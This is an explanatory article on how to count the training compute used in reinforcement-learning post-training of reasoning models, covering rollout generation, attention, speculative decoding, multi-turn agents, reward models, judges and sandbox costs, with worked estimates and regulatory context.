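# Measuring compute in reinforcement learning and reasoning-model post-training

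## How reasoning models are trained, and what the pretraining formula counts

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. For large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, researchers usually estimate it from the size of the model and the amount of text it processed. This estimate suits pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text across a large collection of documents. Since late 2024, developers have put growing effort into a later stage called reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model writes many attempts at a task, a program or a second model scores them, and the training software adjusts the model to make attempts like the better ones more likely. Models that learn in this way to work through a problem at length before answering are called reasoning models. The usual estimate counts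 only part of the computation in RL.

Forecasters want the full number because it helps them estimate how long fast progress can last. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, argued in 2025 that if RL compute kept growing tenfold every few months, it would soon catch up with the total training compute of the largest models and then slow to that total's growth rate, about fourfold a year. The timing depends on how much compute RL already uses, which few developers disclose. Researchers need a common scale to compare methods. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026), for example, uses the pretraining formula to put runs of different model size and duration on one axis. Regulators increasingly use compute to identify models of potential concern, as *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) describes. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold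 at 10²⁵ operations. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, treats compute as a proxy for capability until more direct measures mature. Omitting most of RL from the count would make it a less reliable proxy and could put a model on the wrong side of a regulatory threshold.

### Tokens, parameters and FLOP

Language models process text in tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones. The pretraining formula comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). That paper's dataset had 16.2 billion words, which became 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens per word.

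A parameter is one of the adjustable numbers inside the model. Training changes these numbers, and using the model means multiplying them with numbers that represent the text. A FLOP (floating-point operation) is a single addition or multiplication of two real numbers. FLOP measures an amount of work, while FLOPS, or FLOP/s, measures speed. The explainer *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* warns that mixing up the terms leads to errors of an order of magnitude.

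### Where the 6 comes from

Nearly all the arithmetic in a transformer, the standard design for language models, is matrix multiplication. A layer takes a list of numbers representing one token, multiplies it by a grid of parameters and produces another list. Each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition, so a layer with n parameters uses 2n FLOP per token. (This rounds up very slightly, since adding d products takes d − 1 additions.) Running the token through every layer to get a prediction is called the forward pass.

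To learn from the prediction, the software measures how wrong it was, a quantity called the loss, and works back through the layers to find out how each parameter contributed. This is the backward pass, and it costs twice as much as the forward pass because every layer needs two results. An appendix to *TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on models of satellite data, sets out the count for a layer that computes y = xWᵀ, where x is the input, W the grid of n parameters and L the loss:

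- the forward pass, y = xWᵀ, costs 2n FLOP;
- the gradient for the inputs, ∂L/∂x = (∂L/∂y)W, costs 2n FLOP, and the layer before needs it to do its own calculation;
- the gradient for the parameters, ∂L/∂W = (∂L/∂y)ᵀx, costs 2n FLOP, and it determines how this layer's parameters should change.

That makes 6n per token. Adding up the layers gives 6N for a model with N parameters, and D tokens of training give

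training FLOP ≈ 6 × N × D.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, gets the same figure by multiplying the compute for the forward pass by three. For a hypothetical model with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP, which would take about ten days on a cluster that sustains 10¹⁸ FLOP per second.

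In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its blocks of parameters, N is the number of parameters that a token passes through. D is the number of tokens processed, counting repeats, so it can far exceed the size of the dataset. A model trained on 61 billion tokens 164 times has a D of about 10 trillion.

The formula also leaves out attention, the operation that relates each token to the tokens before it, whose compute depends on the length of the text. *CWM* (2025), a report on an open model for code, gives the training compute of attention as 6 × S × d × L per token, where S is the length of the sequence in tokens, d is the width of the model (how many numbers represent a token) and L here is the number of layers. A standard transformer has about 12 × L × d² parameters, so attention adds a fraction S/(12d) to the 6N. With a width of 8,192, that is about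 1% at 1,024 tokens, the length Kaplan and colleagues mostly used, and about 33% at 32,768. They could safely ignore attention, but it is probably too large to leave out when counting the compute of a model that reasons over tens of thousands of tokens.

The European Commission (2025) offers AI companies the same formula in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, but seems to have garbled this condition. A footnote allows the approximation when the number of parameters is significantly larger than one twelfth of the context length, whereas the condition in the derivation is about the model's width. Any model with a billion parameters meets the footnote's condition.

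By convention, the count also excludes recomputation. To save memory, many training runs discard intermediate results and recompute them during the backward pass, which raises the actual compute from 6N towards 8N FLOP per token. The European Commission lets providers leave this out too.

### Where RL comes in the sequence

A pretrained model continues text, which is different from answering questions well. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described what became the standard sequence for teaching a model to answer well. They first trained GPT-3 on examples of good answers, many written by paid contractors. Next they had contractors rank alternative answers from the model, and trained a reward model to predict the rankings. Finally they used RL to train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scored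 highly. The datasets were small by pretraining standards, with about 13,000 prompts for the first step, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for RL.

Training on examples of good answers is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Mechanically it is close to pretraining, since the model again learns to predict the tokens of a text that already exists, and 6 × N × D works for it just as well. (If another model wrote the examples, the writing is a separate cost.)

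Training for reasoning still ends with RL, but the score often comes from a different source. For mathematics and code, a program can check the answer against a known result or run it on test cases, so a reward model may not be needed. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning models this way and also departed from the usual order of steps. One model, R1-Zero, went straight from pretraining to RL because the developers suspected that human examples would limit what it could discover. DeepSeek first fine-tuned its successor, R1, on a small set of examples, then applied RL, a second round of fine-tuning and a second round of RL. Such mixtures make it hard to say where "reasoning training" begins, a problem Epoch AI also met when it tried to compare developers.

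### One step of RL

RL methods differ mostly in how they use scores to update the model. A common choice for reasoning models is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. One GRPO step works as follows.

1. The training software draws a batch of prompts, for instance mathematics problems with known answers.
2. The policy, meaning the model in training, writes a group of G separate attempts at each prompt. Each attempt is a rollout. The policy picks its tokens partly at random, so the rollouts differ. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per question.
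3. A checking program or a reward model gives each rollout a score, its reward.
4. The software subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the rollout's advantage: Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / std.
5. The software runs the rollouts through the policy again, forward and backward, and changes the parameters so that tokens from rollouts with a positive advantage become more likely and tokens from the others less likely.

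The next step starts with new prompts and the updated policy. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) groups the same work into three stages: generation, assessment and training.

Suppose the policy writes eight rollouts for a problem, and each gets a reward of 1 if its answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. If two are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct rollout gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Correct rollouts get a larger advantage when they are rarer. If six of the eight were correct, each correct one would get only about +0.58. In this basic version, every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, including the tokens of a false start that the model later corrected.

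Two safeguards keep the policy from changing too abruptly. The software caps how much a single update can gain by changing a token's probability, and it applies a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from a reference model, which is a frozen earlier copy of the policy. Computing the penalty requires running the rollouts through the reference model as well.

GRPO simplifies Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the method that Ouyang and colleagues used. PPO trains a second model, called the critic, alongside the policy, so it doesn't need a group. The critic estimates from a partial answer how much reward is still to come, and the advantage reflects whether the rollout turned out better or worse than the critic predicted. The critic is typically about as large as the policy and needs its own forward and backward passes. According to Besta and colleagues, a standard PPO setup uses four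 large models: the policy, critic, reward model and reference model.

Dropping the critic therefore saves a good deal of memory and arithmetic, but the group of samples must then supply the baseline. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO often uses far more samples per prompt for this reason, and generating them offsets some of the saving. PPO and GRPO may be closer in the quality of their results than GRPO's popularity suggests. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the *Nature* version of the R1 paper, compares them on mathematics problems with a fairly small model. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with a common default setting and nearly as well after careful tuning. Tuning also takes compute, which a count of the final run alone would leave out.

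### Four assumptions that RL breaks

The pretraining formula describes a simple situation. The text already exists, each token goes once through the forward pass and once through the backward pass, and only one model does any work. To get from FLOP to hardware time, an estimator also has to assume that the chips stay reasonably busy. Pretraining comes close to this picture. In RL only the update at the end of each step resembles it:

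- The policy has to write its own training data before it can learn from them, so every token has already cost computation by the time the update starts.
- Other models take part, since a reward model and a reference model may each process every rollout, and under PPO the critic learns from them as well.
- Some of the data end up unused, because a group in which every rollout succeeds or every rollout fails has advantages of zero and teaches the policy essentially nothing about the task.
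- Hardware waits while the longest rollouts finish or a slow check runs, and Epoch AI accordingly assumes lower utilisation for RL than for pretraining, though its stated reason is that generating text uses chips less fully than training does.

Waiting doesn't change the number of operations, but it makes the conversion between operations and hours unreliable. Unused data cause a subtler problem because they make D ambiguous. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) describes a setup that collects rollouts with non-zero advantage in a buffer and updates the model only once the buffer holds a full batch. If half of all rollouts have zero advantage, the policy generates two tokens for every one it trains on, and "training tokens" in a paper could refer to either number.

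The European Commission's guidelines ask providers that train on synthetic data that are not publicly accessible to count the compute used to generate them, including any data they discarded. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, all 100 count. That passage doesn't mention rollouts by name, but they fit the description. Providers may exclude compute used to train reward models and value functions. A PPO critic is a value function, so a provider could leave out the compute used to train a model as large as the policy.

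The Commission also accepts estimates with an error margin of 30%. Whether a provider could apply 6 × N × D to the RL stage and stay within that margin depends on how large the stage is relative to pretraining, and on how much compute it takes to generate a token compared with training on it.

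## Counting the compute used to write rollouts

To write one token, the policy makes a forward pass and no backward pass. That costs 2N FLOP, a third of what pretraining spends per token. Reading a token of the prompt costs about the same, so the basic term is

FLOP for rollouts ≈ 2 × N × (tokens written + tokens read).

It is easy to forget that generating tokens requires no backward pass. *How to Train Your LLM Web Agent* (2025) estimates its compute with constants adapted from an NVIDIA benchmark, which come to 6 FLOP per parameter before any multiplier for the backward pass. The paper therefore seems to count its evaluation tokens, which need only a forward pass, at three times the compute they actually use.

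Using the total parameter count of a mixture-of-experts model as N causes a bigger error. DeepSeek-V3, the pretrained model behind R1, has 671 billion parameters, but according to Epoch AI each token uses only 37 billion of them. Each mixture-of-experts layer has one expert that processes every token and 256 others, of which only 8 process any given token. Using the total would overstate the compute 18-fold.

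### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

The policy first processes the prompt's tokens in parallel, as in pretraining, in a stage called prefill. It then writes the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. This second stage, called decode, is much slower on real hardware, but it takes the same 2N FLOPs per token.

The key-value cache lets a model write each new token with a forward pass over only one token. For every token it processes, the model stores two lists of numbers per layer, a key and a value, which later tokens need for attention. Without the cache, the model would have to process the 5,000 earlier tokens again to write token 5,001, and a 10,000-token answer would take about 50 million token passes instead of 10,000.

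Exact formulas include small corrections. Besta and colleagues count one fewer decode step than there are tokens in the answer, because prefill produces the first token. *LEAP-LLM* (2026), a paper on models that interpret heart recordings, separately counts the model's last layer, which computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. During prefill, this layer runs only once, at the end of the prompt. With a vocabulary of 150,000 and a width of 5,120, it has about 0.8 billion parameters, or 2% of a 32-billion-parameter model, so an outside estimate can ignore this correction.

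How much the prompt adds to the compute depends on its length and on how many times the policy processes it. If a group has G rollouts, the prompt has S tokens and the average answer has T, processing the prompt separately for each rollout gives G × (S + T) tokens per group, which is how Besta and colleagues count. If the rollouts share one cache of the prompt, the total is S + G × T.

In practice, rollouts in a group often share the forward pass over their prompt. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from RL post-training, reports that an inference engine already shares this pass when it receives the whole group as a single request, so switching on a separate prefix cache saves essentially nothing more. The separate cache did cut rollout time by 26% when successive batches began with the same text of about 1,500 tokens. But Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026) point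 out in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* that a cache is valid only for the parameters that produced it, so the policy has to process even a familiar prompt again after each update.

For mathematics this hardly changes the total. A 200-token prompt before a 10,000-token answer adds 2% if the policy reads it for every rollout and about 0.1% if it reads it once for a group of 16. For questions about long documents, videos or charts it can change the total a lot. *PrefixFlow* (2026) reports that in such tasks the shared prompt makes up between 75.8% and 98% of the median rollout. At 98%, the prompt is 49 times as long as the answer, and a group of 16 costs about 12 times as much without sharing as with it. (Sharing during generation also doesn't guarantee sharing during the update, where standard GRPO software encodes the prompt again for each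 rollout, as *Prefix Grouper* (2025) describes.)

### How many tokens the policy writes

For answers written in a single turn, the number of written tokens is

tokens = steps × prompts per step × G × average length.

Consider a dense model, meaning one in which every token uses all the parameters, with N = 32 billion. It trains for 1,000 steps, with 512 prompts per step, 16 rollouts per prompt and an average of 10,000 tokens per rollout. It writes

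1,000 × 512 × 16 × 10,000 ≈ 8.2 × 10¹⁰ tokens,

which cost

2 × (3.2 × 10¹⁰) × (8.2 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 5.2 × 10²¹ FLOP,

before attention and leaving out the short prompts.

A developer chooses the number of prompts and rollouts before training and knows the number of steps when it stops, and papers sometimes report all of these. The average rollout length is harder to determine because developers don't set it, and it usually changes during training as the policy learns to reason for longer. Epoch AI inferred from a chart in DeepSeek's paper that R1-Zero's answers averaged about 4,000 tokens over the whole run but reached about 8,000 by the end. Multiplying the number of rollouts by the finished model's average answer length would therefore give about twice the right number of tokens, while using answers from the first few steps would give too few. The maximum length that the software allows gives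 only an upper bound.

Developers don't need the average length, since they can add up the rollout lengths in their logs. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) defines rollout tokens this way, as a sum over every prompt and every rollout in its group, and counts 2N FLOPs for generating each token. Outsiders usually have to guess the average, and any error in it causes a proportional error in the compute estimate.

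### Budgets counted in rollouts

Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, avoid the problem by counting rollouts instead of tokens. They define sampling compute as

C = prompts per step × rollouts per prompt × steps,

because one can't reliably predict how many tokens a run will generate. Their question is how best to divide a fixed C among the three factors.

Most of their experiments used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, on mathematics problems. They sorted the problems by how often the model solved them before training. It solved problems in the easy set between 30% and 60% of the time and those in the hard set at most about 6% of the time. They varied the number of prompts per step from 32 to 1,024 and the number of rollouts per prompt from 8 to 2,048, capped the total number of rollouts per step, and tracked each run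 as the number of steps grew. Including experiments on two other models, the study used about 120,000 accelerator-hours on Nvidia H200s.

The best number of rollouts per prompt rose with the budget and then levelled off. Runs with few rollouts per prompt improved quickly but plateaued early, while runs with many started more slowly and ended higher. On the easy set with 32 prompts per step, the best value settled at 512, and raising it to 2,048 brought no further gain. The best value settled lower on the hard set. Cheng and colleagues think this is because large groups use much of the budget on problems the model still can't solve, where it learns little or nothing, so the compute is better used for extra updates on problems within reach. On the easy set, the number of prompts per step mattered less than rollouts per prompt. Changing it moved the validation score over a range of 1.9%, compared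 with 9.2% for rollouts per prompt. On the hard set, the two ranges were close, at 2.2% and 3.1%.

Copying G from older papers is therefore risky for an outside estimate. A developer with a large budget who followed the advice might use several hundred rollouts per prompt, and an estimator who assumed 16 would underestimate the number by more than a factor of ten. But 512 isn't a reliable figure for other runs, because it comes from a small model and a fixed set of 6,000 problems. When Cheng and colleagues cut the set to 500 problems, the best value fell to 256.

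C also leaves out a lot of compute. It excludes the update, which Cheng and colleagues assume grows in proportion to sampling because they train on the data they collect. That assumption would fail in a run that discards a changing share of its rollouts. C also excludes the reference model, which their recipe uses on the easy set but not on the hard set, so equal values of C on the two sets represent different amounts of compute. The experiments cover only single-turn problems with short prompts.

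Cheng and colleagues treat rollout length as part of a constant, which is their largest omission for the purpose of counting compute. They checked this by repeating the analysis with tokens in place of rollouts and got nearly the same curve, but with a shallower slope, because the models that performed best at large budgets also tended to write longer answers. A rollout therefore uses more compute in some runs than in others. That seems harmless for choosing settings, which is their aim, and their cap of 8,192 tokens per answer limits the differences. But counting rollouts would be a poor way to compare the compute of two developers whose models write answers of very different lengths.

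### What long answers add

The 2N leaves out attention, just as the 6N of pretraining does. Suppose the policy is writing a token with c tokens before it. In each layer it compares the new token with c stored keys, which takes 2 × d × c FLOP, where d is the width of the attention operation (often the same as the width of the model). It then adds up the c stored values, weighted by the results, for another 2 × d × c. With L layers, this makes

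attention FLOP per written token ≈ 4 × L × d × c.

*Efficiency-Effectiveness Reranking FLOPs for LLM-based Rerankers* (2025) uses the same expression, which goes back to Kaplan and colleagues. As the answer grows, so does c. *LEAP-LLM* sums the cost over an answer of n tokens that follows a prompt of S tokens. With the vocabulary layer included in N, the result is

2 × N × n + 4 × L × d × (n × S + n(n − 1)/2).

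The first part grows in proportion to the length of the answer and the last part with its square. If the 32-billion-parameter model in the example has 64 layers and an attention width of 5,120, attention adds about 10% to the writing cost at 10,000 tokens, for a total of 5.8 × 10²¹ FLOP. At 40,000 tokens per rollout it would add about 41%. (For simplicity, the running example keeps the figure without attention.)

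Attention compute grows with the square of rollout length, so the average length isn't quite enough to calculate it. Two rollouts of 2,000 and 18,000 tokens average 10,000, but they need 64% more attention compute than two rollouts of 10,000 tokens each.

A model's design can affect attention's share of compute more than the context length does. Epoch AI compared the context lengths at which attention uses as much compute as the parameters. For Llama 3 70B, a dense model from Meta, this happens near 50,000 tokens. That agrees with the formula for a standard transformer with 12 × L × d² parameters, where the two are equal at c = 6d, or about 49,000 tokens for Llama 3 70B's width of 8,192. For DeepSeek-V3, it happens near 5,000 tokens. V3 uses multi-head latent attention, which compresses the cache to save memory but requires more arithmetic during decode. It also has few active parameters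 for its size, which keeps the parameters' compute small.

Techniques that shrink the cache don't necessarily change the amount of arithmetic. In grouped-query attention, several attention heads (the parallel units that carry out the comparisons) share one set of keys and values. This makes the cache smaller, but each head still makes its own comparisons, so *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) multiplies the compute by the number of heads that make comparisons.

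Epoch AI used its result to count 4 FLOP per active parameter, instead of 2, for each token that R1-Zero wrote, based on an average answer length of 4,000 tokens. This may be somewhat high, because a token in a 4,000-token answer has on average only about 2,000 tokens before it. With the crossover near 5,000, that gives about 2.8 FLOP per parameter. But R1-Zero's answers varied in length, and the long ones contain more than their share of the tokens, so the right figure is probably between 2.8 and 4.

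### Drafts that the policy rejects

The counts so far assume that the policy does one token's worth of work for each token written, which isn't true of speculative decoding. In this method, a small draft model proposes the next K tokens, and the policy checks them all in a single forward pass. The policy keeps the proposals before the first one it rejects, replaces that one with its own token and discards the rest. *SPEC-RL* (2025) explains that the acceptance rule gives the text exactly the same probabilities as if the policy had written it alone. The method saves time because checking several tokens in parallel takes little longer than writing one, but it doesn't reduce the policy's arithmetic and usually increases it.

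*Vegas* (2026) gives a small example with three drafts per round. The draft model proposes "The cat sit". The policy keeps "The" and "cat" and changes "sit" to "sat". In the next round it accepts all three drafts and adds one more token, which it gets from the same pass. The text is now seven tokens longer. Each pass covered four positions, the three drafts and the token before them, so the policy did eight tokens' worth of work, 14% more than it would have done alone. In general,

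FLOP per token kept ≈ [2 × N × (K + 1) + 2 × N_draft × K] / τ,

where N_draft is the size of the draft model and τ the average number of tokens gained per round. *ReAnchor* (2026) defines τ so that it includes the policy's own token. If the draft model proposes 15 tokens per round and the text grows by 4, the policy does four times the usual arithmetic. An estimate based on the length of the finished rollouts would miss three quarters of it.

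RL also offers an unusual source of drafts, since the policy trains on the same problems repeatedly. *SPEC-RL* keeps the rollouts from the previous pass through the data, has the current policy check them, and generates new tokens only from the first rejected token onward. This reduces decoding, but checking still takes 2N FLOPs per token. Suppose the policy checks an old answer of 10,000 tokens in one pass, accepts the first 6,000 and writes 4,000 new ones. Compared with writing 10,000 tokens from scratch, it decodes 60% fewer tokens but does 40% more arithmetic.

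Whether to count rejected drafts is a matter of convention. *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* groups speculative decoding with recomputation during the backward pass, as work that the chips perform but standard model accounting leaves out. Treating the two alike seems reasonable, and leaving out rejected drafts lets an outsider estimate the count without knowing K or τ. However, the count then measures how much text the policy produced rather than how much arithmetic the developer's hardware did.

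### Agents that read more than they write

A policy that uses tools writes a command, reads the output and continues, often many times in one rollout. Gholipour and colleagues describe such a rollout as an alternating sequence of actions, which the policy writes, and observations, which the tools or the environment return. A count based on written tokens leaves out the observations, even though the policy has to process them at the same 2N per token as a prompt.

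How often the policy processes the prompt and tool outputs depends on whether the engine keeps its cache between turns. For example, an agent might start from a 2,000-token prompt and take 50 turns, writing 200 tokens in each and receiving 800 tokens of tool output between turns. It writes 10,000 tokens altogether. If the cache lasts the whole rollout, the policy processes the prompt and each tool output once, for a total of 51,200 tokens including those it writes. If the engine drops the cache after every turn, the policy reprocesses the entire history on the next one, and the total rises to about 1.34 million. Counting only the written tokens would understate the compute by a factor of about 5 in the first case and more than 130 in the second.

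Real systems probably fall between these extremes. Caches are large. The figures in *Optimzing our LLM RL Pipeline*, a developer's account of building a small RL library, imply over a gigabyte for a single 10,000-token rollout with a model of only 1.7 billion parameters. When memory runs short, an engine has to evict some cache entries. *ZeRO-Prefill* (2026) describes the common rule of removing the least recently used entries first, which makes an agent more likely to lose its cache while it waits for a slow tool. Some schedulers that Gholipour and colleagues survey try to prevent such losses by sending each turn to the machine that already holds its history, or by limiting how many agents may occupy the cache at once. Changing the model's parameters mid-rollout also invalidates the cache, however much memory is free.

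Repeated reading matters little in short exchanges. *What Broke & Why* found that caching saved only 0.5% of rollout time when the whole history was a few brief turns. The compute used for repeated reading grows roughly with the square of the number of turns, so it is mainly a problem for long tasks such as software engineering or browsing.

*Divergent Paths* (2026) trains an agent with 8.19 billion parameters and logs the prefill and decode tokens for every rollout. Generation accounts for 89% of the baseline compute and the update for 11%. At 2N FLOPs per generation token and 6N per training token, the policy must have processed about 24 tokens during generation for every token in the update. Some of the gap comes from groups that the software discarded because all their rollouts got the same reward. Discarding alone would explain the gap only if about 96% of the generation tokens were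 in those groups, so repeated reading may well account for much of the rest.

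## Counting the compute used to score rollouts: verifiers, reward models, judges and environments

The policy can't learn from a rollout until something scores it. The compute for scoring can be close to zero, or it can exceed what the policy used to write the rollout. This depends mostly on what does the scoring:

- A rule-based verifier, the kind of checking program used for mathematics and code, needs little or no accelerator compute but may take a long time on CPUs.
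- A reward model reads the answer and returns a number. This costs 2 FLOP per token for each of the reward model's own active parameters.
- A judge is a language model that writes an assessment before it gives a score, so it costs 2 FLOP per active parameter for every token it reads and every token it writes. Many papers call it a generative reward model.
- An environment, such as a code sandbox or a browser, uses CPUs and memory for as long as the rollout lasts, and sometimes calls other models or paid services.

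Many runs mix scoring methods, so estimating their compute requires knowing what share of the rollouts each method scores. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a run that sends each sample to the verifier or reward model for its kind of task. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and AJ, 2025) reports that Alibaba trained Qwen3 with rules, judges that had a reference answer and judges that did not. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) lists a language model as the judge for two of the task sets in its main RL stage. These sets hold about 15,000 of roughly 350,000 tasks. A separate stage, which trains on human preferences, then uses a judge for every answer.

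### Where the costs fall in DeepSeek's system

The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* divides DeepSeek's RL system into four modules, which makes it easy to see which module each use of compute belongs to.

| Module | What it runs | What to count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rollout | the policy | 2N FLOP per token read or written |
| Inference | the reward model and the reference model, in a forward pass over finished rollouts | 2 FLOP per active parameter of each model, per token |
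| Rule-based reward | a code executor, an answer matcher and a format checker | CPU time, no model FLOP |
| Training | the policy, and a critic if the method needs one | the update |

The rule-based module doesn't load a model into GPU memory, but DeepSeek notes that it tends to be slow. The system therefore runs it asynchronously. While the code executor tests finished answers, the rollout module can generate others and the inference module can run its forward passes. This overlap hides the delay but doesn't reduce the compute used. The other three modules run one at a time, and each moves its models out of GPU memory when it finishes.

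Some developers also limit the checking itself. *Nemotron 3 Nano* caps unit tests at 50 per programming problem to save time. In *Sandman*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced what delayed training steps in coding-agent runs at Amazon. Running the tests took 8–11% of step time with one test suite and 38% with two. While accelerators wait for such checks, they add to GPU-hours but not to FLOP.

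### Reward models and judges

For a judge with N_J active parameters,

judging FLOP ≈ 2 × N_J × (tokens read + tokens written) × number of rollouts,

if it assesses each rollout once. Suppose the running example uses a dense judge with 32 billion parameters, which reads each 10,000-token rollout and writes 1,000 tokens about it. The run has about 8.2 million rollouts, so judging costs

2 × (3.2 × 10¹⁰) × 11,000 × (8.2 × 10⁶) ≈ 5.8 × 10²¹ FLOP.

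That is more than the 5.2 × 10²¹ FLOP that writing the rollouts cost. The judge is as large as the policy, and it processes 11,000 tokens for every 10,000 that the policy writes. Even a reward model of the same size that returned only a number would cost as much as the writing, because reading a token takes as much arithmetic as writing one. (All these figures leave out attention.)

The compute used for judging depends heavily on whether the judge's input includes the policy's reasoning. In *Nemotron 3 Nano*, the judge is given only the final answer. If the final answers in the running example were 1,000 tokens long, judging would take about 1.0 × 10²¹ FLOP, a fifth as much as generating the rollouts.

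The judge's size relative to the policy also varies a lot. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025) uses a judge with 8 billion parameters for a mixture-of-experts policy with roughly hundreds of billions in total. *Efficient Resource-Shiftable RL Post-training with Generative Rewards* (2026) tests a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with a 9-billion-parameter judge, and a 7-billion-parameter policy with Qwen3-30B-A3B as the judge. Qwen3-30B-A3B is much larger than that policy in total but uses only 3 billion parameters per token, so it needs less than half as much compute per token. Similarly, the judge in *Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) has 116.8 billion parameters but uses 5.1 billion per token. In the running example, that judge would use about 9.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and counting its total parameters would overstate this 23-fold.

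How much the judge writes depends on its instructions. A prompt in DeepSeek's supplement tells a judge to produce its own answer before comparing two others, so 1,000 tokens may be too low for judges that work this way. (Zhao and colleagues list DeepSeek-R1 among the models trained with judges, but the forward pass in DeepSeek's inference module fits a reward model that returns a number better.)

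Generating written assessments also takes a lot of time. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares an 8-billion-parameter generative judge with a probe, a small trained scorer on top of a 1.7-billion-parameter model, in otherwise identical RL runs. Judging took 24.98 hours with the generative judge and 2.33 hours with the probe, a ratio of about 10.7. The difference in model size explains a factor of about 4.7, and the remaining factor of 2.3 probably comes mostly from writing assessments token by token. The probe also produced the better policy, with a final score of 0.643 against 0.594.

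More reasoning by the judge doesn't reliably help either. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), policies trained with a specially trained 4-billion-parameter judge reached a peak rating of 961 when the judge answered directly and 803 when it reasoned first. A developer might reasonably choose the judge that uses less compute, so an outsider shouldn't assume that a well-funded run uses one that reasons at length.

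### Pairs, rubrics and votes

The examples so far assess each rollout once, but many recipes need more assessments. If a judge compares answers in pairs, a group of G rollouts has G × (G − 1)/2 possible pairs. *Nemotron 3 Nano* uses 16 answers per prompt, so comparing every pair would take 120 comparisons. It compares each answer only with the next one in a ring, which takes 16. With 128 prompts per step, this reduces judge calls from 15,360 to 2,048. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) builds its judge from the same base model as *Nemotron 3 Nano*'s judge, with 22 billion active parameters, but compares all pairs. For a group of 16, its judge would read each answer 15 times instead of twice.

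Rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a good answer should meet, can also multiply judge calls. If the judge checks each criterion in a separate call, it may have to reread the whole rollout each time. *RubricEM* (2026), which trains a research agent, instead scores each rollout on all criteria in one call. It uses eight rollouts per question and one more call per question to write the rubrics, so a batch of 32 questions takes 288 calls. The paper estimates that this saves 60–70% of the judge's cost compared with scoring each rubric separately. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) checks only half the criteria, which cut judge requests by 49%.

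Training an agent may require a score for every turn. In an example from *PAIR* (2026), each training step has 256 rollouts and needs about 1,500 scores, which adds up to 0.77 million over 500 steps. *PAIR* estimates that a judge would need about 107 GPU-hours to produce these scores, plus API fees. *PAIR* instead computes its scores from model activations already in memory, which takes about two and a half minutes in total.

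Voting requires a new assessment for each vote. To write four assessments of each rollout, the 32-billion-parameter judge in the running example would use 7.3 × 10²¹ FLOP if it processed each rollout once and 2.3 × 10²² FLOP if it processed the rollout again for every assessment.

*Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) is an extreme case. It trains a small model to suggest concepts that help a larger, frozen model solve problems. To score eight suggestions for one problem, the larger model writes 128 answers per suggestion, and a judge assesses all 1,024. The paper reports that scoring accounts for almost all the training compute, so an estimate based only on the small model's tokens would miss nearly all of it.

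### Why training time is a poor guide

Developers can overlap judging with other work as easily as they can rule-based checks, so that it adds less time to a run. *RRC* (2026) runs several copies of its judge in parallel while the policy trains, so a run takes almost the same time as the baseline even though it uses more judge compute. *SeekJudge* (2026), which trains agents to operate a computer, starts judging before a rollout has finished. This cut the overhead from 18.3 to 7.9 seconds per round, but the paper measures waiting time, so the reduction is weak evidence of any saving in compute.

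*Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization* reports that its judge made training 33% longer, from 8.8 to 11.7 hours. The judge also ran on its own GPU, so the run used five GPUs instead of four. GPU-hours therefore rose by about 66%, from 35.2 to 58.5.

### Sandboxes and CPUs

Coding agents need somewhere to run commands and edit files. At Amazon, each rollout gets its own sandbox, typically with 2 virtual CPUs and 8 GiB of memory, and a second sandbox is used to test the result. Yan and colleagues report that 122 training runs used 3.1 million sandboxes in two weeks. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger system, which also handles evaluations. One unit has nearly 160 CPU nodes with 30,000 cores and about 250 TB of memory, and it holds about 380,000 concurrent sandboxes at its peak. *Kimi-Dev*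 (2025) reported support for more than 10,000 sandboxes.

Smaller experiments often fit on a single machine. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026) uses 8 accelerators and 184 CPU cores for coding tasks, and *CUA-Sandbox* (2026) uses 8 accelerators and 192 CPU cores for agents that operate browsers and desktops. These ratios of 23 and 24 cores per accelerator mostly reflect how manufacturers build servers. *SWE-MiniSandbox* limited its sandboxes to 32 cores in the main comparison.

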